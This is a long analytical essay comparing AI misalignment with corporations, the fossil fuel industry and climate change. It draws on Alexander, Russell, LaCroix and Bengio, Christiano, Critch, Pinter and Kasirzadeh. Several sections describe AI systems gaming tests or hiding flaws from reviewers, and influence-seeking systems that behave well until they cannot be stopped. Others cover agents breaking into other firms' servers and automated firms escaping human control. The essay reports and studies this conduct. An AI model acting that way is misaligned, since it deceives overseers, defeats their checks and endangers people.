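In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that much of the difficulty of restraining companies comes from how they pay the people who are supposed to do it. Executives and board members hold stock options, so they profit when the company succeeds in raising its share price. In AI terms, O'Reilly writes, the human overseers have the same reward function as the machine.

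Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known account of how competition can cause misalignment that nobody wants. His 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* takes its title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever makes civilisation so much worse than its members would like. Alexander argues that people competing for something, such as profit or votes, will get a chance to pull ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who take it win, and the others copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone still competing has given up the same thing and nobody has an advantage.

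One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each month, waste from one farm costs every farm on the lake $1, and a filter that removes it costs the owner $300. If *n* of the other farms have no filter, an owner with a filter earns 700 − *n* dollars and an owner without one earns 999 − *n*, which is $299 more whatever the others do. But if every owner reasons this way, they all earn nothing, whereas with filters they would each earn $700. The example illustrates Butler's point about competition with numbers, and it doesn't require the owners to be greedy.

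Alexander lists several things that can keep a race to the bottom from getting all the way there. Sometimes competitors have resources to spare, or they reach physical limits, as when exhausted workers stop producing. Companies also have to please customers and attract workers, which ties profit to what people want. Governments can impose rules on everyone at once.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that people who were only 95% selfish would do much better. But in Alexander's lake example, an owner who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents still wouldn't install a filter, because its benefit to the other 999 farms would be worth about $50 to them, far less than the $299 it costs. Even perfectly selfish owners would vote for a law requiring filters, however, since it would be worth $700 a month to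 each of them. The outcome depends on whether anyone can pass and enforce such a law.

These accounts of misalignment call for different remedies. Lent would grant charters only to companies that commit to social and environmental goals as well as financial ones. When he wrote, more than 2,000 companies had voluntarily been certified against such standards. His proposal makes sense if charters cause the misalignment. If competition causes it, a company with such a charter may lose business to one without, and only a rule that binds all companies will help.

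### How far people have lost control

Lent claims that corporations "have literally taken over the world", and cites a finding that 69 of the 100 largest economies are companies. That count compares companies' sales with governments' revenues, which is a poor measure of who can give orders to whom. A supermarket chain may take in more money than a small state and still have to admit that state's food inspectors. Kuipers is more careful, expecting subjugation at worst. He compares humans' possible fate to that of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. On the whole, he thinks people still have the power to change the laws that created corporations.

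Stross uses the history of the car as evidence both that regulation works and that it falls short. In the 1930s brakes on all four wheels were optional, in the 1950s seat belts were not standard, and in the 1970s, by his account, cars still had no crumple zones. Regulators made manufacturers improve safety, although road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. He names two common ways regulation fails. Under regulatory capture, officials side with the industry they oversee, partly because the people who understand a complicated technology have mostly worked in it. Under regulatory lag, a rule arrives after the technology has moved on. The European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, and Stross thinks it would have been useful around 1995. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had estimated that it went through five years' worth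 of change every twelve months, which would make that 16-year delay equivalent to about 80 years.

Economists have disputed how much power the largest companies have. In the BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang complained that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. An economist's reply on Digitopoly, *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), argued that these companies attract a great deal of scrutiny and hold back because of it. Both were partly right. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, nearly four years after the government sued.

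Most individual companies are not beyond control. They go bankrupt, rivals buy them and courts break them up. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of an S&P 500 company has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now. The claim that people have lost control is more plausible for the corporate form as a whole, because no rich country could abolish companies without wrecking its economy. As with Butler's machines, though, people may still be able to correct particular companies.

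### Comparing a corporation with a superintelligence

The most detailed case against the comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at practically every mental task. The entry goes through the abilities such a system would have and compares each with what a corporation can do.

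How far a company can outperform its individual members depends largely on whether they can divide the task. Boeing's engineers together design a far better airliner than any one of them could, since one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear. Go can't be divided this way. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, a company the size of Microsoft enters a Go match in 2010. It could choose the strongest player on its staff, but it would not play much better than that person, and it would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999, tens of thousands of people voted over the internet on chess moves against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and lost.

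Arbital describes corporate strategy as more like Go than aircraft design. Companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. Hiring more people doesn't make a company think faster, because ten people can't finish one person's train of thought in a tenth of the time. The table compares a company with a paperclip maximiser.

| Ability | Large corporation | Hypothetical paperclip maximiser |
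|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into parts | Far better than any individual | Adds copies of itself that cooperate perfectly |
| Problems that need one mind | About as good as its best member | Can enlarge a single mind |
| Speed of thought | The same as its staff | Too fast for people to react |
| Strategy | Individuals can often see a better plan | Tactics that no human has imagined |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise, but can't redesign its members | Rewrites its own algorithms |
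| Unity of purpose | Staff also pursue their own interests | Pursues paperclips and nothing else |
| Rivals | Companies, governments and a public of similar ability | Possibly none, if it takes an early lead |

A share price can make a company look smarter than it is. Investors' bets make the price very hard to beat, but no comparable mechanism guides the company's decisions, and the price often falls just after the company does something stupid. A company could set up an internal prediction market where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Hardly any have done so, and Arbital suggests that the results would probably embarrass overconfident managers.

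Companies also won't do some things because they consist of people. An executive who had a rival's boss murdered would personally risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. Directors and employees would presumably oppose a plan that would kill them, as a paperclip-maximizing AI's plan would. And a company can't ignore everyone else, because it needs suppliers and customers and operates among governments and competitors whose people think as fast as its own.

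This restraint protects insiders better than outsiders. Tobacco companies consisted entirely of people and still kept selling cigarettes, and Arbital acknowledges that some corporations have behaved psychopathically towards the rest of the world. The entry also judges companies mainly as planners, although much of what they do well comes from trial and error. A subscription service can test hundreds of versions of its cancellation page and keep whichever loses the fewest customers. After a few years the page may be maddening, even though nobody intended that. The company does better at this narrow task than any strategist. But the method needs many inexpensive trials and a countable result, so it is little help with a plan that gets only one attempt.

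### Whether the likeness makes AI less worrying

Chiang used the comparison to argue that fear of superintelligence is a kind of projection. He started from Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this believable because their own companies behave this way, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

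Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble superintelligent AIs in that both would be non-human optimisers. People at Facebook, for example, know that friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to the conclusion drawn from this resemblance, arguing that fusion power plants would work much as stars do, yet nobody infers that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He also pointed out that the worry started with Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than with Silicon Valley's billionaires, and that technology executives took it up later.

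The projection argument fails even if Chiang was right about the billionaires, because where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. He also argued more directly that the strawberry-picking AI lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and he found it odd that a machine could outthink everyone and still lack it. His own example weakens this argument, because the people who run companies have insight, as Chiang says, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If capable people inside a company can know better and carry on regardless, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI would stop.

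Arbital rejects two inferences from the comparison between corporations and superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than corporations because they are a precedent for it. The second is that corporations are "the real danger", which changes the subject unless someone has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

Chiang's later statements don't depend on either inference. In an interview quoted in Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. In an essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he asks how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, the consulting firm, and serving as "capital's willing executioners". Here the company owns the AI and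 is no longer a picture of what AI might be like.

### Companies that run on AI

Most of the limits on Arbital's list exist because companies consist of people, and companies have been replacing people with software for decades. The Go example no longer holds, because in 2017 Google beat the world's best player with a program, AlphaGo, without needing an employee who could have won the match. A company that can buy or build a better mind than any of its employees has is no longer limited by the ability of its best employee.

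Kuipers took this to its extreme in 2012 by imagining a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. He thought this was a plausible goal for companies that see human work only as a means to an end. Alexander gave the example of a coffee plantation, which has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. Once a robot can pick the beans more cheaply, that pressure disappears.

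Some checks on companies would last longer than others as AI replaces employees. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign in protest, and companies lose that check when those jobs disappear. An AI system may also refuse orders, but mainly in ways that its developer has trained into it or failed to train out. Trading and programming can become much faster, while deliveries, building work and lawsuits still take weeks or years. Courts can still punish a company's director, as long as the law requires the company to have one. Stross worried most about speed, because he thought that laws already control companies poorly and would be even less effective against software that changes faster than legislators can respond.

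O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that create and own them. If so, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants may still be misaligned with everyone else. According to InkWell Management's *The Handover*, Runciman believes humanity's fate will depend more on how states, corporations and thinking machines interact than on people's own dealings with AI. A power-seeking AI would gain power more easily if it had a company's bank account and lawyers.

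People who are relaxed about AI can take some comfort from the history of corporations. Companies have pursued aims at odds with the public's for centuries, and over the same period people have become richer, safer and healthier, partly thanks to companies. This shows that a society can survive a good deal of misalignment. But it may have survived misaligned companies because they have the weaknesses on Arbital's list, so their history doesn't show that it could survive a misaligned system without those weaknesses.

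People who are worried about AI can point out how badly governments have handled even corporations, which are slow and clumsy optimisers. O'Reilly's example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Purdue was eventually penalised, but the opioid epidemic went on. If officials could not stop one drug company in time, it is hard to be confident that they would stop something quicker and more capable. The inference is not conclusive, because AI is easier to handle in some ways. Engineers can test a model in thousands of staged situations before releasing it and retrain it if it does badly, and no regulator could have done that to Purdue. But the engineers work for companies, which decide how much testing is enough.

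O'Reilly wants governments to borrow from company law by registering AI models above a certain level of power and requiring regular disclosures and audits, with something like accounting standards for what developers must report. A notice of a lecture by Runciman, TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), likewise calls for adapting the checks on governments and corporations to AI. Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it in time. O'Reilly cites how slowly bank regulators acted as mortgage-backed derivatives spread before the financial crisis. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had published audited accounts for the previous year.

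## Fossil fuels as an example of pursuing the wrong objective, 2019 to 2026

Russell's comparison of AI to the fossil fuel industry is narrower than the comparison to corporations in general, because it concerns a single industry and one large harm that the industry's objective left out. This makes it possible to use numbers to work through what goes wrong, and to see which parts of the argument also apply to a machine.

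Russell was making this comparison around the time he published *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI. In the remarks that the NZ Herald reprinted, he treats oil as one case of a wider fault, which is that shareholder capitalism gives companies a bad objective. His slides for a 2020 lecture extend the fault to whole disciplines, listing economics, statistics and control theory with AI as fields that optimise an objective supplied from outside. The slides also give an example that involves both a company and a machine, a social media program that maximises clicks. The program can get more clicks by learning what people want, or by changing people so that they become more predictable.

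Russell explains in an interview that a system pursuing the wrong objective does more harm when it is more skilled (Russell and Woodson, 2020). Chess programs never consider bribing the referee because they are not smart enough, but a smarter program with the same objective would. By the same reasoning, a badly run oil industry would have found less oil, lobbied less effectively and done less damage.

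Russell has not been consistent about who is to blame. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he thinks it silly to blame corporations for maximising profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". He also claims that the fossil fuel industry outwitted everyone. Both claims can be true, but they fit together awkwardly because companies that lobby also help write the rules.

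### One missing cost

A firm sells fuel at 10 per unit, and making *q* units costs it *q*²/2, so its profit is 10*q* − *q*²/2. Each extra unit costs more to make than the one before, and the firm stops at 10 units, where the cost of making another reaches the selling price. Its revenue is then 100, its costs are 50 and its profit is 50.

Each unit also does 4 of harm to people who neither make nor buy the fuel. Ten units do 40 of harm, so the net benefit is only 10, ignoring any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. With the harm counted, the quantity to maximise is 10*q* − *q*²/2 − 4*q*, which peaks at 6 units. The firm would then earn 42 and do 24 of harm, for a net benefit of 18. The net benefit is higher because the last four units add only 8 of profit but do 16 of harm.

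With a tax of 4 per unit, the firm chooses to produce 6 units. It keeps 18 after paying 24 in tax, which is 32 less than it earned before, so it would be worth spending up to 32 to stop the tax. Everyone else gains 40 in total, counting both the revenue and the reduced harm, but if a million people share that gain, none of them has much reason to spend time fighting for it. The firm can therefore defeat the tax without being cleverer than its opponents. A legal limit of 6 units would produce the same output and cost the firm only 8, so it would have less reason to resist.

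The tax also depends on someone measuring the harm. If the firm can hide its emissions from inspectors for 1 per unit, it will do that to avoid the tax of 4 per unit. Each unit then costs it only 1 extra, so it makes 9 units.

| Situation | Units | Profit before tax | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Tax of 4, accurate measurement | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
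| Tax of 4, firm hides its emissions | 9 | 40.5 | 36 | 4.5 |

The tax the firm evades is worse than no tax, because the firm spends money on hiding its emissions and still pollutes almost as much as before.

Training an AI system has similar parts. A developer might reward a coding agent for every test its program passes. The reward corresponds to profit, the agent's shortcuts correspond to units of fuel, and the harm is the security holes that the tests don't check for. The developer can add a penalty for each hole a reviewer finds, which works like the tax. An agent that learns to write holes the reviewer misses is doing what the firm did with its emissions, and one that tampers with the tests is doing something closer to lobbying.

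Number 4 is the weakest part of this mapping, because harm from AI has no common unit like the tonne of carbon. Russell gives an example from image recognition in his interview with Woodson. People use about 20,000 categories of visible object, so a program can mistake one for another in roughly 400 million ways. Nobody has ever written down how harmful each error would be, and engineers have usually counted them all as equally bad. But confusing two breeds of terrier hardly matters, whereas a Google program that labelled a person as a gorilla caused great distress.

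Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the objective. The fuel firm would be in the same position if it cared about the harm but thought it equally likely to be 0 or 8 per unit. If it had to guess, it should make 6 units, for an expected net benefit of 18. If it could find out first, it would make 10 units in the harmless case and 2 in the harmful one, raising the expected net benefit to 26. Asking would therefore be worth 8. Russell argues that a machine in this position would ask people for permission before doing anything risky and would let them switch it off, because its goal is to avoid harm and they may have information it lacks. A firm that cared only about profit would gain nothing from asking.

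### Why optimisers end up at the edge of the rules

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) develops the comparison between companies and learning systems more formally. Travis LaCroix is a philosopher, and Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. They reason mainly in the opposite direction from Russell, using what has worked in AI to consider how governments should regulate companies.

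Both kinds of system, in their account, solve a problem of the form

maximise *R*(*x*), subject to *g*₁(*x*) ≤ 0, *g*₂(*x*) ≤ 0, and so on,

where *x* stands for the available choices, *R* is the profit or reward, and each *g* is a rule. If the reward and the rules are all linear and the reward can't grow without limit, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. This isn't true of every problem. For companies, LaCroix and Bengio suggest a simple check, which is to ask whether the company could make more money if a particular law disappeared. If it could, its best plan is already pressed up against that law. They take the lobbying of large companies against regulations as strong evidence that this is common.

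The fuel firm produces up to the legal limit only if that limit is below 10 units, where its profit peaks. A limit of 12 makes no difference to it. With a limit of 6, it makes exactly 6. If a legislator misjudges the harm and sets the limit at 7, the firm makes exactly 7, since it has no reason to leave a margin for the legislator's mistake. So any error in a rule that restrains the firm leads to harm.

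LaCroix and Bengio also doubt that anyone could write the rules accurately enough. Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a short list of rules could not reproduce what such a network does. They think moral judgement is similar. A regulator that tries to spell out "do no harm" will leave gaps that a powerful optimiser will find. They would therefore rely more on broad principles, which people interpret case by case.

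Their evidence for this second step is weaker. One of their examples is Google Translate, which garbled the opening of a Hemingway story before adopting deep learning and translated it almost perfectly afterwards. But the earlier version used statistical methods, which also learned from examples, so the improvement is little evidence of how learning compares with written rules. A translation program also gets an enormous number of examples with good answers attached, while a company gets a few court rulings, often years late. Companies can pay lawyers to argue about what each ruling means, so vague principles may favor the company with the best lawyers.

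These differences belong in the column of negative analogies, which LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge they left empty. Their positive column pairs AI alignment with the principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone you hire to do what you want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already pointed out that employment contracts are full of gaps too. Contracts work tolerably well because courts and custom fill the gaps, but an AI system has nothing similar to fill them unless its developers find a way to supply it.

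### When the objective is harder to see

A tax corrects a missing cost that people can identify. *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world in which people gradually lose the ability to identify such costs.

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can try many ways of getting Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It can't use trial and error in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded. Institutions already lean towards measurable goals, and machine learning pushes them further in that direction by searching through far more strategies than people could.

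In Christiano's story, people rely on proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they want. Profit stands in for serving customers, which works well enough for a while. As the search for profit gets more powerful, it leads to manipulation, the capture of regulators and eventually theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and improve the proxies, until the system is so complicated that they need machines to improve it, and those machines are also pursuing something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind. Meanwhile people are getting richer, so educated people remain divided about whether anything is wrong, and may never all agree that it is.

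Christiano's argument extends the example of the fossil fuel company to a case where the objective omits more and more costs and overseers become less able to see them. The argument rests partly on a forecast about institutions, which could be wrong. Competitors expose frauds, customers leave, and journalists and courts sometimes hold companies to account. The argument depends on these checks improving more slowly than the optimisers they check.

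The post then considers the danger that training could produce an AI system that seeks influence for its own purposes. The oil industry is a poor guide to this danger, because an oil company's objective is known to be profit, which it reports every quarter. Developers choose an AI system's reward, but training favours any system that scores well, whatever its reasons. An influence-seeking system would score well too, because a good score would get it deployed. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so one might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to scheme.

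Once such systems were widespread, they would have reason to behave well until people could no longer recover from a failure. Christiano imagines a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster setting off a cascade in which many automated systems stop doing their jobs at once. A better tax would not prevent this, because such a system would pay it only as long as paying was useful.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) emphasizes competition more. In its "production web" story, companies buy AI software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can also manage their staff. Companies that hold back begin to lose business. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they can agree deals faster. Their software starts to upgrade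 itself. The companies replace their remaining workers, giving them very generous retirement packages.

Goods become extremely cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case against the firms, because American competition law is based mainly on harm to consumers. The firms' real objectives are now large, opaque sets of numbers left over from the software's early training. By the time people agree that these objectives don't include keeping humans alive, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

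Critch retells the story, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers and then with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. A member who wanders off will rejoin the others, and it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Oil production is partly like this. If one company had stopped drilling in 1990, its rivals would probably have replaced most of its oil.

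Christiano objects that Critch's companies fail their own shareholders, who die with everyone else. In his view, an AI system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and aligning each system better with its owner would prevent this outcome. He also thinks looking after people would cost too little to decide the competition between companies. Suppose a company spends 5% of its income on human welfare and reinvests the rest, while its rivals reinvest everything. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 6,300-fold, so it has fallen behind but survived. This assumes that slower growth is the only penalty. In a market where the fastest bidder gets every contract, a small handicap could be fatal. But the companies might accept a rule that binds them all, as the owners in Alexander's lake example would.

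### Prices as a restraint on misaligned agents

Markets might also restrain misaligned AI without anyone intending it. They did not restrain carbon emissions this way, because an oil company's emissions did not make its next barrel less profitable. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers AI agents whose misbehaviour does cost their owners money. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are Pinter's own.

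Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. Its AI agent puts *a* units into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to something the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. The agent cares about the firm's expected profit and also about its test score, which rises with *b* but by less and less. If it diverts anything, it does so up to the point where one more unit of capacity would be worth the same in either use:

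*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The right-hand side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit, where *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the score and *b*₀ governs how quickly the gain declines. On the left, *m* is the share of profits the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms together.

Suppose first that this risk is fixed and that agents everywhere divert a little more capacity to the test. Firms now have less useful AI, so they want fewer workers to go with it. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so wages fall until firms want to employ all of them again. Useful AI work is now scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper, so another unit of that work brings in more profit than before. That raises the left-hand side and draws some capacity back from the test. Pinter calls this price discipline. It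 works only because the agent gives some weight to profit, since an agent that gave weight only to its score would not respond to wages.

The common disaster weakens the discipline. Pinter's motivating case is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, which shows that one firm's agents can harm other firms. In the model, the probability of a common loss is

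*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *X* is the total amount that all agents divert and *ξ* is how sensitive the risk is to it. The loss destroys part of the economy's output but leaves the agents' scores alone. As *X* rises, a loss becomes more likely and *m* falls, so useful work counts for less compared with the test. The agents divert more, which raises *X* and lowers *m* again. If the loss reduced scores and profits in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

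When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. In one illustrative example, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity, though the 35% state is unstable because small errors in what agents expect push the economy away from it. The chance of a common loss, which destroys 99% of output in this example, is about 14% in the best state and nearly 99% in the worst. Agents have the same objectives in both states, but in the worst they divert 87% because they expect the others to do the same, which makes useful work hardly worth doing.

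The model also contains an externality like that of the fuel firm. Investors choose how much AI capacity to install while taking the common risk as given, although together they raise it. In one numerical example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best. With two industries, a tax on AI capacity can do harm, though it looks like the obvious remedy. If the makers of electronic devices install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software companies' agents back to useful work. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small tax on AI capacity raises human welfare if the government levies it in one industry and lowers it in the other.

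Paying for closer checks on agents can help less than expected, for a related reason. When all firms check more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving a little money from new capacity to checking still helps.

Most of the quantities in the model have not been measured, so Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, "for now". The exercise is exploratory and relies on the kind of system whose reliability is in question. The model is more useful for identifying what would have to be true for prices to restrain AI agents. The agents would have to care about their owners' profits, and a disaster would have to be about as bad for the agents as for people.

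### What Exxon knew and what AI companies say

None of these models includes what the people inside a company know about the harm it does. For oil, there is unusually good evidence of what they knew. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared actual global warming with all the available forecasts of it that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, had recorded between 1977 and 2003.

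Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The study also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72 ± 6%, while those that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and they rejected the idea of a coming ice age.

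In public, ExxonMobil emphasised doubt. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. The company has said that people who claim "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions from its records.

The study supports part of Russell's claim that the industry outwitted everyone. Others could have discovered what Exxon knew, since its scientists published some of their results in journals and governments had similar forecasts. But the company was able to make a well-supported result look doubtful for years. In the fuel example, the firm knew that the harm was about 4 but told the inspector that nobody could say, and it did not make fewer units as a result of what it knew.

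Leaders of AI companies have talked about the danger far more openly. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that in September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Days after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced in July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

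They have still kept building more capable systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Russell directs his criticism at governments. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth (Fortune, 2026). This is consistent with his view that the public writes the rules, and with the competitive pressure in Critch's story.

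AI executives who warn of the danger and keep building are not necessarily hypocrites. Exxon's scientists could check their forecast, in degrees per decade, against measured temperatures, but no one has a comparable forecast for AI. Coxon put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%, but this is a personal judgement, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood of losing control "unusually ambiguous". An executive may sincerely believe that the danger is real and that a careful company in the lead reduces it. AI executives would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, whereas an oil executive in 1980 could expect most of the damage to come later and fall on other people. Still, some suspicion is warranted, because this belief justifies a very profitable business and warnings about how powerful a product might become also help to advertise it.

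Giving general warnings is different from being open about particulars. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a forum post from 2024, criticizes the leading AI companies for publishing selectively and having employees sign non-disclosure agreements. It also compares the companies to an AI system that resists correction. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back and changed the board. The comparison is loose here, because much of the resistance came from employees who disagreed with the board. Employees who can refuse to cooperate are normally a check on a company, though in this case they overrode the board, which is also a check. A Google DeepMind employee replied to the post that many of its arguments would apply equally to individual safety researchers. The post's author fairly answered that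 individuals have far less money and power.

A dispute in October 2026 more directly concerns what outsiders can find out. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak believed the company objected to the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and responded that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

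Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent. A company has legitimate reasons for policies that protect details of its models, but it can also use those policies to withhold bad news. The case does show that the contrast with Exxon is less sharp than the public warnings suggest. Exxon's general statements were misleading, but some of its detailed forecasts appeared in journals. An AI company could be frank about the danger in general and still withhold the test results a regulator would need to decide whether to stop a particular model.

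Journalists began publishing Exxon's internal documents in 2015, 38 years after the earliest forecast in the *Science* study, whereas Amodei's warning was about the next six to twelve months.

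## Climate change as a model of how AI harm could build up, 2023 to 2026

Exxon's scientists could forecast warming decades ahead because carbon dioxide and its effect on temperature both build up over time. Some writers on AI use this build-up as their model, without comparing AI to the oil companies. They suggest that AI, like emissions, could lead to catastrophe through a huge number of additions that each look harmless.

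The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed this idea most fully. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster, as in Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

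Researchers already study most of the smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social risks. People who worry about extinction have tended to treat these risks as separate and less important. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that year that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this division is a mistake, because enough social harm can become existential.

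Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harm to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor although the total may change the climate irreversibly. She makes the same comparison with nuclear arsenals, where each new weapon slightly raises the risk of war. The philosopher Toby Ord had contrasted these two dangers, describing nuclear weapons as the sudden one and climate change as "the aggregation of small effects". Both descriptions of nuclear weapons are reasonable, since the stockpile grew over decades but a war could be over in an afternoon. So "decisive" and "accumulative" may describe different stages of one danger as well as two kinds of danger.

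The distinction has caught on to some extent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long review of AI risks, uses it to divide what it calls systemic risks, and classes mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of public knowledge as accumulative.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

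By then AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Personalised propaganda and faked video have damaged public debate so badly that people hardly have shared facts to argue from. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance they used to associate with dictatorships, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

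Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and the crash sets off riots. Governments need the public to believe them, but after years of fakery, people don't. AI systems that run hospitals and communications start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

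Kasirzadeh bases the story on systems analysis, the tradition that produced World3, and follows a disturbance through four stages. It starts in one place, spreads along the connections between systems, grows as failures feed one another, and finally tips the whole into a different state. Interaction matters in the third stage. For example, if a city's power supply and a hospital's backup generator each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the two are independent, they fail together in 1% of years. If the same software runs both and one attack can disable it, they could fail together in as many as 10% of years, making the risk to patients up to ten times higher even though neither system has become less reliable.

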